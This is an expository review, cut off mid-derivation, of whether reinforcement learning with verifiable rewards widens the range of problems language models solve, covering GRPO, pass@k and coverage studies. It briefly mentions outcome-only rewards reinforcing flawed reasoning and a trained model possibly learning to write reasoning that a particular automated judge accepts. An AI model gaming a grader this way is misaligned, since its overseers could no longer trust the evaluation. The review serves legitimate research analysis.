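# Does Longer Reinforcement Learning Teach Language Models New Reasoning, or Were Earlier Runs Stopped Too Soon?

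## How the training works, how its reach is measured and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many solutions to a problem, such as one from a mathematics competition, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The training then makes solutions like the successful ones more likely. Because no person has to grade the solutions, developers can train on tens of thousands of problems. RLVR became widely known through OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which made long written-out reasoning standard in the field in 2024 and 2025.

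Reinforcement learning usually makes a model better at answering on the first try. It is less clear whether it also enables the model to solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the same models before reinforcement learning (the starting models). They found that the starting models solved more problems when allowed up to a few hundred tries at each. NVIDIA's ProRL team (short for prolonged reinforcement learning) replied that runs like these had stopped after a few hundred training steps, and that models trained for several thousand steps find solutions the starting model cannot reach. Evaluating that reply requires knowing what happens in a training step and what "cannot reach" could mean for a system that draws its answers at random.

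### A model as a probability distribution over answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software running the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is therefore a product, which Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, write as

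$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the usual word in reinforcement learning for a rule that picks actions. Here the policy is just the model.

A model is very unlikely to produce any particular long solution. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the whole solution has a probability of about 4 in 100,000. But a problem usually has an enormous number of acceptable solutions, which differ in wording or method. The model's success rate on the problem, $p$, is the total probability of all these solutions. Training changes $p$ on every problem, raising it on some and lowering it on others, and the dispute is about the pattern of these changes.

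### One training step

Most of the work in the dispute uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a closely related algorithm. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

Each training step begins with sampling, in which the trainer picks a batch of problems and has the current model write a group of separate attempts, or rollouts, at each. The group size varies. NVIDIA's long training used 16 rollouts per problem for most of the run, according to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the ProRL team's companion report.

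A checker then scores each rollout. In mathematics, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, NVIDIA's checker runs all the tests, and the reward is the fraction that the program passes. Because the reward depends only on the outcome, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

GRPO then converts the rewards into advantages, which express how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$,

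$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. Suppose 2 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$ and each wrong one gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. The two large positive numbers and the fourteen small negative ones cancel exactly. A single success among 16 would earn +3.87. With eight successes the advantages are +1 and −1, and with fifteen it is the lone failure that stands out, at −3.87. So GRPO pushes hardest on whatever is rare in the group. (Some systems score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0, among them *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The subtraction and division remove the difference, and the advantages come out the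 same.)

If all 16 rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all 16 succeed, so the model learns nothing from either group. *DAPO* therefore discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results, and the NVIDIA team adopted this practice. The filter saves effort, but it can't create a signal from groups that have none. A problem with a success rate of 0.02 yields at least one correct rollout in about 28% of groups of 16. At a success rate of 0.0002, that happens in roughly one group out of 313. The algorithm therefore gets the least signal from problems at or beyond the edge of the model's ability, which matter most to the dispute.

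In the last step, the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and the tokens of below-average rollouts less so. All the tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a mistaken line in a solution that reaches the right answer is reinforced as much as the other lines. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction its advantage favours, moving it further does not improve the objective. The probabilities at each position must add up to one, so making one continuation more probable lowers the combined probability of the others, some of which may also have led to correct answers.

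The next step samples from the updated model. Training can therefore directly reinforce only solutions the model produces. Other solutions could still become more likely, because the model uses the same weights for every problem and practice on one may carry over to another.

Published step counts are hard to compare because the amount of training per step varies. In their own comparison of algorithms, Yue and colleagues used 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, or 1,024 rollouts per step. NVIDIA used 256 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 4,096 per step, and *DAPO* used 512 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 8,192. Yue and colleagues report results for 450 steps in that comparison, which is about 461,000 rollouts, or about 113 steps in NVIDIA's setup. Comparing hundreds of steps with thousands therefore, if anything, understates how much more training the long runs involved.

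### Entropy and the KL penalty

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, about 0.33 for a 90–10 split between two outcomes, and about 0.69 when the two are equally likely. Entropy falls as training concentrates probability on a few outputs, and a steep early fall is called entropy collapse. This collapse hinders GRPO because nearly identical rollouts earn identical rewards, which give no training signal.

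Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, distinguish token entropy, the uncertainty at each token, from answer entropy, the variety among final answers. In NVIDIA's model, token entropy rose with training while answer entropy fell. High token entropy is therefore weak evidence that a model still tries different answers.

The KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy, which is at first the starting model. The trainer subtracts $\beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$ from the objective, usually estimating the divergence token by token as $x - \log x - 1$, where $x$ is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the current model. This is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The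 coefficient $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL*. *DAPO* drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to diverge from where it began. The penalty might protect the starting model's range of solutions, but it might also prevent the model from finding others. NVIDIA's compromise is the reference reset, which keeps the penalty but from time to time replaces the reference copy with a recent version of the model.

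### Counting the problems a model can solve

Accuracy on one attempt is a poor measure of which hard problems a model can solve, since a problem that it solves once in fifty tries will usually look like one it never solves. The standard alternative is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The metric comes from research on program synthesis, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues gave it its current form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Their programming model Codex solved 28.8% of a set of hand-written problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

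For a single problem with success rate $p$, and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this over its problems. Nobody knows $p$, of course, so evaluators draw $n$ samples and count the $c$ correct ones. Putting $c/n$ in place of $p$ looks natural but gives a biased result, on average too low, because $(1-p)^k$ is a convex function and sampling noise inflates its average. Chen and colleagues use instead

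$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible $k$-element subsets of the $n$ samples that contain at least one correct answer. With 2 correct answers among 16 samples and $k = 4$, there are 1,820 ways to choose four samples, of which 1,001 miss both correct ones. The estimate is 0.45, where the naive formula gives 0.41.

When $k$ equals $n$, there is only one subset, so the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample was correct and 0 if none was. The benchmark score is then the model's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in $n$ attempts. Yue and colleagues set $n$ to the largest $k$ on each of their curves, typically 128, 256 or 1,024. The right-hand end of each curve, which is the part in dispute, is therefore computed from one batch of attempts per problem, without the averaging that smooths the rest of the curve.

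Pass@1 and pass@k at large $k$ can move in opposite directions, and it takes only two problems to show it. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easier problem from 0.3 to 0.9, and lowers it on a harder one from 0.02 to 0.0002. The averages over the two problems are then:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Mean pass@k before training | Mean pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.450 |
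| 4 | 0.419 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.636 | 0.502 |
| 64 | 0.863 | 0.506 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.525 |
| 8,192 | 1.000 | 0.903 |

Training nearly triples the first-try score but cuts pass@256 by almost half, and the trained model loses its lead at the seventh attempt. The chance of solving the harder problem within 256 attempts falls from near certainty to about 5%. The bottom row shows that the trained model can still produce the solution, but so rarely that finding it takes thousands of attempts.

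Which column matters depends on the purpose. Someone who asks a question once and wants the right answer is clearly better served by the trained model. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to probe the limits of a model's ability, not its practical usefulness. For further training, the decline on the harder problem is a drawback, because more than a quarter of its training groups used to contain a correct rollout and now hardly any do.

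At large values of $k$, a model may reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking uniformly at random would give the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. No model guesses uniformly, but the risk is real enough that Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the starting model and the trained one each had 25 problems that it solved in under 5% of attempts. The starting model had at least one validly reasoned solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. That is reassuring, although the figures for the hardest AIME problems were only 5 out of 6 and 4 out of 6. Guessing is less of a concern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of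 tests by luck.

Another is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random as it rises. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for a single attempt and at 0.8 for a hundred. Using one fixed temperature can therefore favour one of two models at large $k$ for reasons that have little to do with what either has learned, so a careful comparison tries several temperatures.

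### What "impossible for the starting model" can mean

The claim that training reaches solutions the starting model cannot produce faces a problem in principle, because softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Wu and colleagues point out that the starting model therefore gives some positive probability, however small, to any finite text the generation rules permit, including every correct solution that fits within the length limit. Yue and colleagues likewise concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts $k$, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct proof. They are interested in whether a correct solution appears within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

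(Strictly, this applies to the model and not to every way of sampling from it. Many evaluations, theirs included, use a rule that cuts off the least likely tokens at each position, and under such a rule some texts really do have zero probability. But that is a fact about the sampler's settings, and changing them would bring those texts back.)

Definitions based on unlimited sampling don't avoid the problem. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it solves at least once under unlimited resampling. Training expands the boundary if the trained model solves some problem that the starting model can't solve at any budget. But if a model is sampled from its full softmax, every problem with a short enough solution is inside the boundary before training begins, so, read literally, the definition makes expansion impossible.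 The paper also distinguishes expansion from efficiency, which is a higher first-try success rate on a problem that both models can solve. This distinction is still useful if "any budget" is replaced with a stated number of attempts. Yao and colleagues do this, treating the boundary at $k$ attempts as having expanded when the probability of a correct action rises above $1/k$.

In practice, "impossible for the starting model" means that nobody saw a correct answer in $n$ attempts. This does establish something. If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ straight failures would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving gives the largest success rate that remains reasonably compatible with the failures:

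$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so the failures don't show that it can't solve the problem. The upper limit falls to 0.29% after 1,024 failures and, as Wu and colleagues calculate, to about 0.037% after 8,192. Even at 0.037%, about one in every 171 groups of 16 rollouts would contain a correct one, and a training run of thousands of steps may repeat the same problem, or closely related ones, many times.

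Noise can also make a handful of problems appear "gained" or "lost" between the starting model and the trained one when nothing has changed. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 8,192 per attempt is solved at least once in about 63% of evaluations with 8,192 attempts, so two evaluations of the same model will disagree about it nearly half the time.

Some of the disagreement is about words, because there is no sharp line between possible and impossible. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the model has in practice gained a new ability, though a sceptic can still correctly say that training only reweighted solutions the model could already produce. Experiments can settle how low the initial success rate can be for training to still raise it to a useful level, and how often that happens.

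### Three claims in one dispute

Even before the current dispute, researchers suspected that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that training improved the answer that a majority of attempts agreed on but not pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. It concluded that training seemed to promote correct responses the model could already give. Yue and colleagues argued in April 2025 that this was true in general, with evidence from several model families and from mathematics, programming and visual problems. The ProRL team argued the opposite the following month. More than a year later, practitioners still treated the question as unsettled. *What Broke & Why* (2026), one team's report on its experience with reinforcement learning, describes a trained model that solved 19 of 30 problems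 within 64 attempts, where its starting model had solved 20. The team cancelled a planned longer run because of that result, but the report concedes that a recipe like ProRL's, which the team had not tried, might behave differently.

The ProRL position contains three claims, and they can be true or false independently:

1. Earlier studies saw the range of solvable problems shrink because their training runs stopped early.
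2. Longer runs reach solutions that the starting model does not.
3. Further training goes on finding such solutions.

If stopping early caused the loss of coverage, coverage tracked through a single run should stop falling at some point and recover. Comparing one team's short run with another team's long one can't test this properly, because too much else differs. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* contrasts "Few-hundred steps, one domain" with more than 3,000 steps in five domains, so even in the company's own summary the longer run also had broader training data, along with several changes to the algorithm. The teams also started from different kinds of model. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues mostly used models that had only been pretrained, while NVIDIA began with a small model that had already learned to reason from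 the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The cancelled run in *What Broke & Why* shows why the cause matters in practice, since a short run is good evidence that a long one would be wasted only if early stopping is not the explanation.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises the ProRL thesis as saying that prolonged training can make some problems reachable that extensive sampling from the starting model did not solve. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), this was demonstrated on tasks where the starting model does poorly, in particular two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. An average can neither prove nor refute the claim that some problems became reachable. If a model becomes able to solve five problems but can no longer solve fifty others, coverage drops, yet the five gains may be real. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*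 (2026) therefore objects to treating a lower pass@256 as proof that nothing new was learned. In its experiments, some initially unsolved problems did become solvable, but a growing number of losses offset them. Testing the claim requires comparing the models on each problem, as Wu and colleagues do when they sort problems into those that both models solve, those that only one solves and those that neither solves. Finding real gains would not show that they outnumber the losses, which is a stronger claim and the one that "expanding the boundary" suggests to most readers.

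Whether discovery continues depends on how many new problems the model learns to solve with each additional thousand steps, and whether that number declines. NVIDIA reported that performance kept improving with more steps and recommended training for longer still. In a later post on a successor method, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA wrote that the same line of work had "hit a wall" after thousands of steps, with gains shrinking and performance in some cases starting to decline. Such a plateau would be evidence against indefinite discovery, but it would not show that the earlier gains were illusory or that a run stopped at 300 steps had already found everything there was to find.

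## Evidence that short training runs narrow the range of solvable problems

The case that RLVR narrows the range of problems a model can solve comes mainly from Yue and colleagues, who in April 2025 compared models trained by other groups, each with its own starting model. In mathematics, the starting models were Llama-3.1-8B, general Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that ran GRPO on the training problems of two standard datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and rewarded only a correct final answer. Yue and colleagues added two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which scored well on the 2024 AIME.

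Both models in a pair received the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. They sampled at temperature 0.6, using only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Yue and colleagues chose 0.6 because the starting model became incoherent above 1.0, while the trained model's results hardly depended on temperature. Each model made 128 attempts per problem on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva (which has many physics questions and free-form answers) and 1,024 on the AMC and AIME competitions. On OlympiadBench, which has harder competition problems, the Qwen models made 128 attempts per problem and the weaker Llama model made 1,024.

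On all six benchmarks, the trained model scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the starting model overtook it after tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led its SimpleRL-Zoo version by about 9 points on Minerva, or roughly 24 of the benchmark's 272 problems. Oat-Zero and DAPO led their starting models by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but fell behind with more attempts.

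The starting models also had broader coverage in programming and in mathematics with images. For programming, Yue and colleagues tested Code-R1, which had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems, and DeepCoder-14B, whose starting model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Their main benchmark was 279 recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They also trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on geometry and tested it on mathematics problems with images, after removing the multiple-choice questions.

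The trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a slice of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23. The trained model, Code-R1, solved 20, gaining one and losing four. These results come from single batches of attempts, so chance could explain a few of the changes. But success rates on Minerva showed a similar pattern. After training, more problems had rates near 1 and fewer had rates of 0.1 or 0.2, but more also had a rate of exactly 0.

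### Whether the starting model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion than lost coverage. They argued that the trained model's solutions were already among those the starting model tends to write, and they tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

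where $T$ is the number of tokens. They picked two AIME problems at random, had each model write 16 answers to both, and computed the starting model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range of the starting model's own answers, so they looked like things it would readily write.

Two problems is a small sample, and perplexity averages over every token in a solution. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token that the starting model gave a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test will therefore probably miss a new idea that appears in one unlikely step when the rest of the solution is routine algebra.

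The trained model's output is less random than the starting model's at the same temperature, but this explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on the AMC problems. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, widened the range of solvable problems instead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, made by distilling DeepSeek-R1 into the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, solved more problems than that starting model at every number of attempts. A model of this size can therefore learn to solve a broader range of problems than it could at the start. The comparison is uneven because distillation supplies solutions from a much larger model, while in reinforcement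 learning the model has to find its own.

Wu and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison, using one starting model (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and one dataset. They measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written solutions, kept or raised coverage on all six benchmarks. DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it on four and raised it slightly on the two AIME sets, by one problem on one and two on the other. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning with one attempt (40.81% against 36.03%), but with 256 attempts it reached only 55.15%, against 66.91% for fine-tuning and 63.24% for the starting model.

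### The objection that the starting model was guessing

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argued that lucky guesses inflate the starting model's score at large k. One example is a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square and, contrary to the problem statement, placed its centre away from the origin, but still reached the correct answer, 480.

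Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, but with the number of fully correct attempts in place of the number of correct answers. There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each one three times. Wen and colleagues report separate results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two, or all three of these checks, and they reviewed some of the doubtful cases by hand.

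They applied the measure to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its starting model. With ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up and sometimes overtook the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 problems, which were published too late to be in the starting model's training data.

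In the abstract of their 2025 version, Wen, Liu and colleagues claimed that reinforcement learning improves correct reasoning "for all values of K". Their 2026 version, published at ICLR, is more specific. The advantage is clear on the two AIME sets but slight on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the starting model can solve nearly every problem with correct reasoning if given enough attempts. They found no improvement on Minerva, and suggest this is probably because DAPO training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 9-point deficit that Yue and colleagues found was also on Minerva, so discounting guesses does not give the trained model a lead there. The stricter measure also showed no gap between Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and its distilled starting model at large k, even on AIME.

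The reliability of the AIME result depends on the judge. If the judge's errors are independent, requiring a solution to pass three times reduces a 20% false acceptance rate to 0.8%. But one model reading the same solution three times may well make the same mistake each time. Wen and colleagues note that the trained model may instead have learned to write reasoning that this particular judge accepts.

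The hand checks by Yue and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least for a smaller model. On GSM8K, they found valid solutions to nearly all of the hardest solved problems for both models. They also tried to remove guessable AIME problems by asking the starting model for answers without any reasoning and dropping each problem it occasionally got right, in fewer than about 5% of tries. On the 18 problems that remained, the two curves still crossed. On the hardest image problems, both models had a valid solution to 7 of 8. The human readers were presumably more reliable than the automatic judge, but they covered only a few dozen problems and a 7-billion-parameter model, while the judge covered whole benchmarks and a 32-billion-parameter model. I don't think either result refutes the other.

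Results also conflict in programming, where luck plays little part. Wen and colleagues compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B, an NVIDIA model trained from a distilled one, with its starting model on six versions of LiveCodeBench. The trained model was ahead on most of them up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1-7B had a similar lead on version 6, all of it from the medium and hard problems. But when Wu and colleagues gave the AceReason pair 2,048 attempts per problem, the two models scored almost the same. The trained model reached 62.5% against 62.8% for its starting model on version 5, and 63.4% against 64.1% on version 6. These trained models did not clearly widen the range of problems they could solve, but unlike Code-R1 and DeepCoder, they did not lose much of it either.

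Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$ and unsound reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$, and a share $p_c$ of the attempts is sound. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of a sound attempt is then

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is always positive, and the average for unsound attempts, $-p_c(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, is always negative. If 20% of attempts are sound, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning on any problem where the assumptions hold. It does not follow that coverage grows, because the argument needs groups with mixed results and says nothing about problems the model almost always fails.

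In their rerun of DAPO, the model answered most of the training problems correctly nearly every time after 400 steps, but on the typical problem only about 70% of its correct answers had sound reasoning behind them. When every answer in a group was correct, training gave no signal to fix the remaining errors in reasoning.

### Chance and token limits

Even when guessing is ruled out, the differences between two crossing pass@k curves may not recur on a new set of problems. Pass@k values at neighbouring k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars at each point cannot establish a crossing. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, therefore resampled whole problems and counted a crossing only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger one.

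By this standard, part of the original evidence is weak. Yang reran four of the SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, on 1,000 problems with 128 attempts each. All four fell behind their starting models between k = 25 and k = 74, but only the 7-billion-parameter pair met the criterion. It met it narrowly, and no longer did after a correction for the number of pairs tested. A real difference can still fail the test, though. In another comparison, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts each, Yang estimated that the test for any loss at all would detect a real loss of the expected size only 21% of the time. Adding problems improves detection far more than adding attempts, so any result from an AIME, which has only 30 problems, warrants caution.

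Token limits also affect the comparison, because an answer cut off by the limit counts as wrong. DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. With an 8,000-token limit, that starting model was cut off in 30.6% of attempts, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, and no crossing was visible. At 16,000 tokens a crossing appeared but was not statistically significant, and at 32,000 it was significant. In this case, the tight limit had put the starting model at a disadvantage and hidden the loss.

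Yang then tested four trained models with a limit of 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems, chosen so as not to overlap with DeepScaleR's training data:

| Trained model | Lead over the starting model at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Significant crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
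| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

Some models thus narrow and others don't, and those that do lose about 2 points of coverage, much less than the 9 points on Minerva. One of the models that fell behind its starting model is NVIDIA's own, after prolonged training. Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four variants of GRPO and tested the results on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts. All four fell behind the starting model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while a version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout.

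The tests are from 2026, but most of these models are from the same generation as those in the original dispute. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a cancelled run that started from a newer model, Qwen3-14B. However, resampling alone could explain that run's loss of a single problem.

### What happened to coverage as training went on

The runs that the ProRL team faulted for stopping early were short. The longest run that Yue and colleagues report for any model they tested is Code-R1's, at 832 steps, and they stopped their own longest run at 450. The 450-step run is more informative than the comparisons of finished models because they measured coverage during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500.

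| Training step | Pass@1, training problems (%) | Pass@1, test problems (%) | Pass@256, test problems (%) | Pass@256, MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

By step 150, the model had gained 14.9 of its eventual 18.1 points in first-attempt score on the test problems and had lost only 0.8 points of coverage. Over the next 300 steps, it gained the other 3.2 points and lost another 4.4 points of coverage. Its first-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the same steps, so most of what it learned in this stretch did not carry over to new problems.

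This timing also matters for Yue and colleagues' comparison of six training algorithms: PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO. The algorithms differ mainly in how they calculate whether an attempt did better than expected. RLOO, for instance, compares each reward with the average of the others, and ReMax compares it with the reward of the model's single most likely answer. Yue and colleagues found that all six performed similarly. First-attempt accuracy on the test problems ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, more than 40 points below the 69.1% that the starting model reached in 256 attempts. Coverage on the test problems ranged from 67.0% for DAPO to 69.7% for Reinforce++, with three algorithms slightly above the starting model, and on MATH500 all six were above it. However, the GRPO figures are identical to those for step 150, before most of the narrowing had happened. The comparison is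 fair evidence that the choice of algorithm hardly affects early gains, but it can't show which algorithm would have kept the most coverage by step 450.

They also tried two changes to the recipe. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, though the starting model still scored higher. They could run this version for only 220 steps, and since coverage fell with each step in the main run, the shorter duration may account for some of the improvement. The other change was a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, ten times the one in *Scaling Up RL*. First-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty, so the penalty reduced the range of problems the model could solve instead of protecting it.

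Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run more closely, with a checkpoint every 30 steps up to step 300 and 256 attempts per problem. They started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, as NVIDIA did for its long runs, so this comparison with ProRL avoids the difference in starting models that complicates most others.

| Training step | Pass@256, OlympiadBench (%) | Pass@256, Minerva (%) | Pass@256, AIME 2025 (%) |
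|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.00 | 62.50 | 70.00 |
| 60 | 86.81 | 59.93 | 73.33 |
| 120 | 86.52 | 62.87 | 73.33 |
| 180 | 84.00 | 59.56 | 63.33 |
| 240 | 82.81 | 61.40 | 66.67 |
| 300 | 79.70 | 58.46 | 66.67 |

The brief gains on Minerva and AIME 2025 amount to one problem each, which is well within the noise. The fall on OlympiadBench is not. By step 300 the model had gained 5 of the 675 problems and lost 61, where at step 30 it had gained 13 and lost 22. New problems did come within reach, in other words, but fewer of them over time, while the losses grew. (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* describes the same turnover.)

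A third series, in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), covers 150 problems with 320 attempts each. Of the 91 problems the model solved at step 50, it still solved 58 at step 275, and it solved no new ones. The comparison is with step 50 rather than the starting model, which matters because the variety of operations in the correct solutions tripled in the first 50 steps, then fell most of the way back. Training may therefore widen a model's repertoire before narrowing it.

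These results do not support the claim that earlier runs lost coverage because they stopped too soon. Within the measured range, stopping sooner would have preserved more coverage. The losses also showed no sign of levelling off. In the run by Yue and colleagues, test coverage fell by 0.8 points, then 1.7, then 2.7 over successive 150-step intervals. On OlympiadBench, coverage fell more than twice as much in the second half of Wu and colleagues' run as in the first.

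But these trends can't be reliably extrapolated to 2,000 or 3,000 steps. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, which used about as many rollouts as 113 of NVIDIA's steps. They trained on one kind of problem, without a KL penalty or reference resets. The decline over those steps is equally compatible with a later recovery under a different recipe and with further decline. If the early-stopping explanation is correct, the recovery would have to begin after the last of these checkpoints.

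## Why training narrows that range, and when it could widen it again

Coverage was still falling when most of the short runs ended. Whether more training would have reversed the fall depends on its cause, and there are two main explanations. Yao and colleagues describe the narrowing as an early stage of training, after which rare but better solutions can become more likely. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* attributes it to the choice of training problems. On this account, most updates go to problems the model can already solve. These updates cannot extend coverage, but they still concentrate probability on fewer solutions.

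### How a rare solution could overtake a common one

Yao and colleagues reduce the model to a single choice among options. In their analysis an option is a token, but it could also stand for a method of attacking a problem. Each option $v$ has a score $z_v$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $\pi(v)$. If the model samples $v$ with advantage $\hat{A}(v)$, the update changes that option's score by $\eta \hat{A}(v)(1-\pi(v))$ and the score of every other option $u$ by $-\eta \hat{A}(v)\pi(u)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A success therefore raises the sampled option and lowers all the others, and a failure does the reverse. Averaging over everything the model might sample gives the expected update:

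$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta z_v) = \eta\,\pi(v)\Big[\hat{A}(v) - \sum_{w}\pi(w)\hat{A}(w)\Big].$$

The sum runs over all options, including $v$, and equals the average advantage. Because of the factor $\pi(v)$ in front, the score of an option the model almost never picks barely changes, however good the option is.

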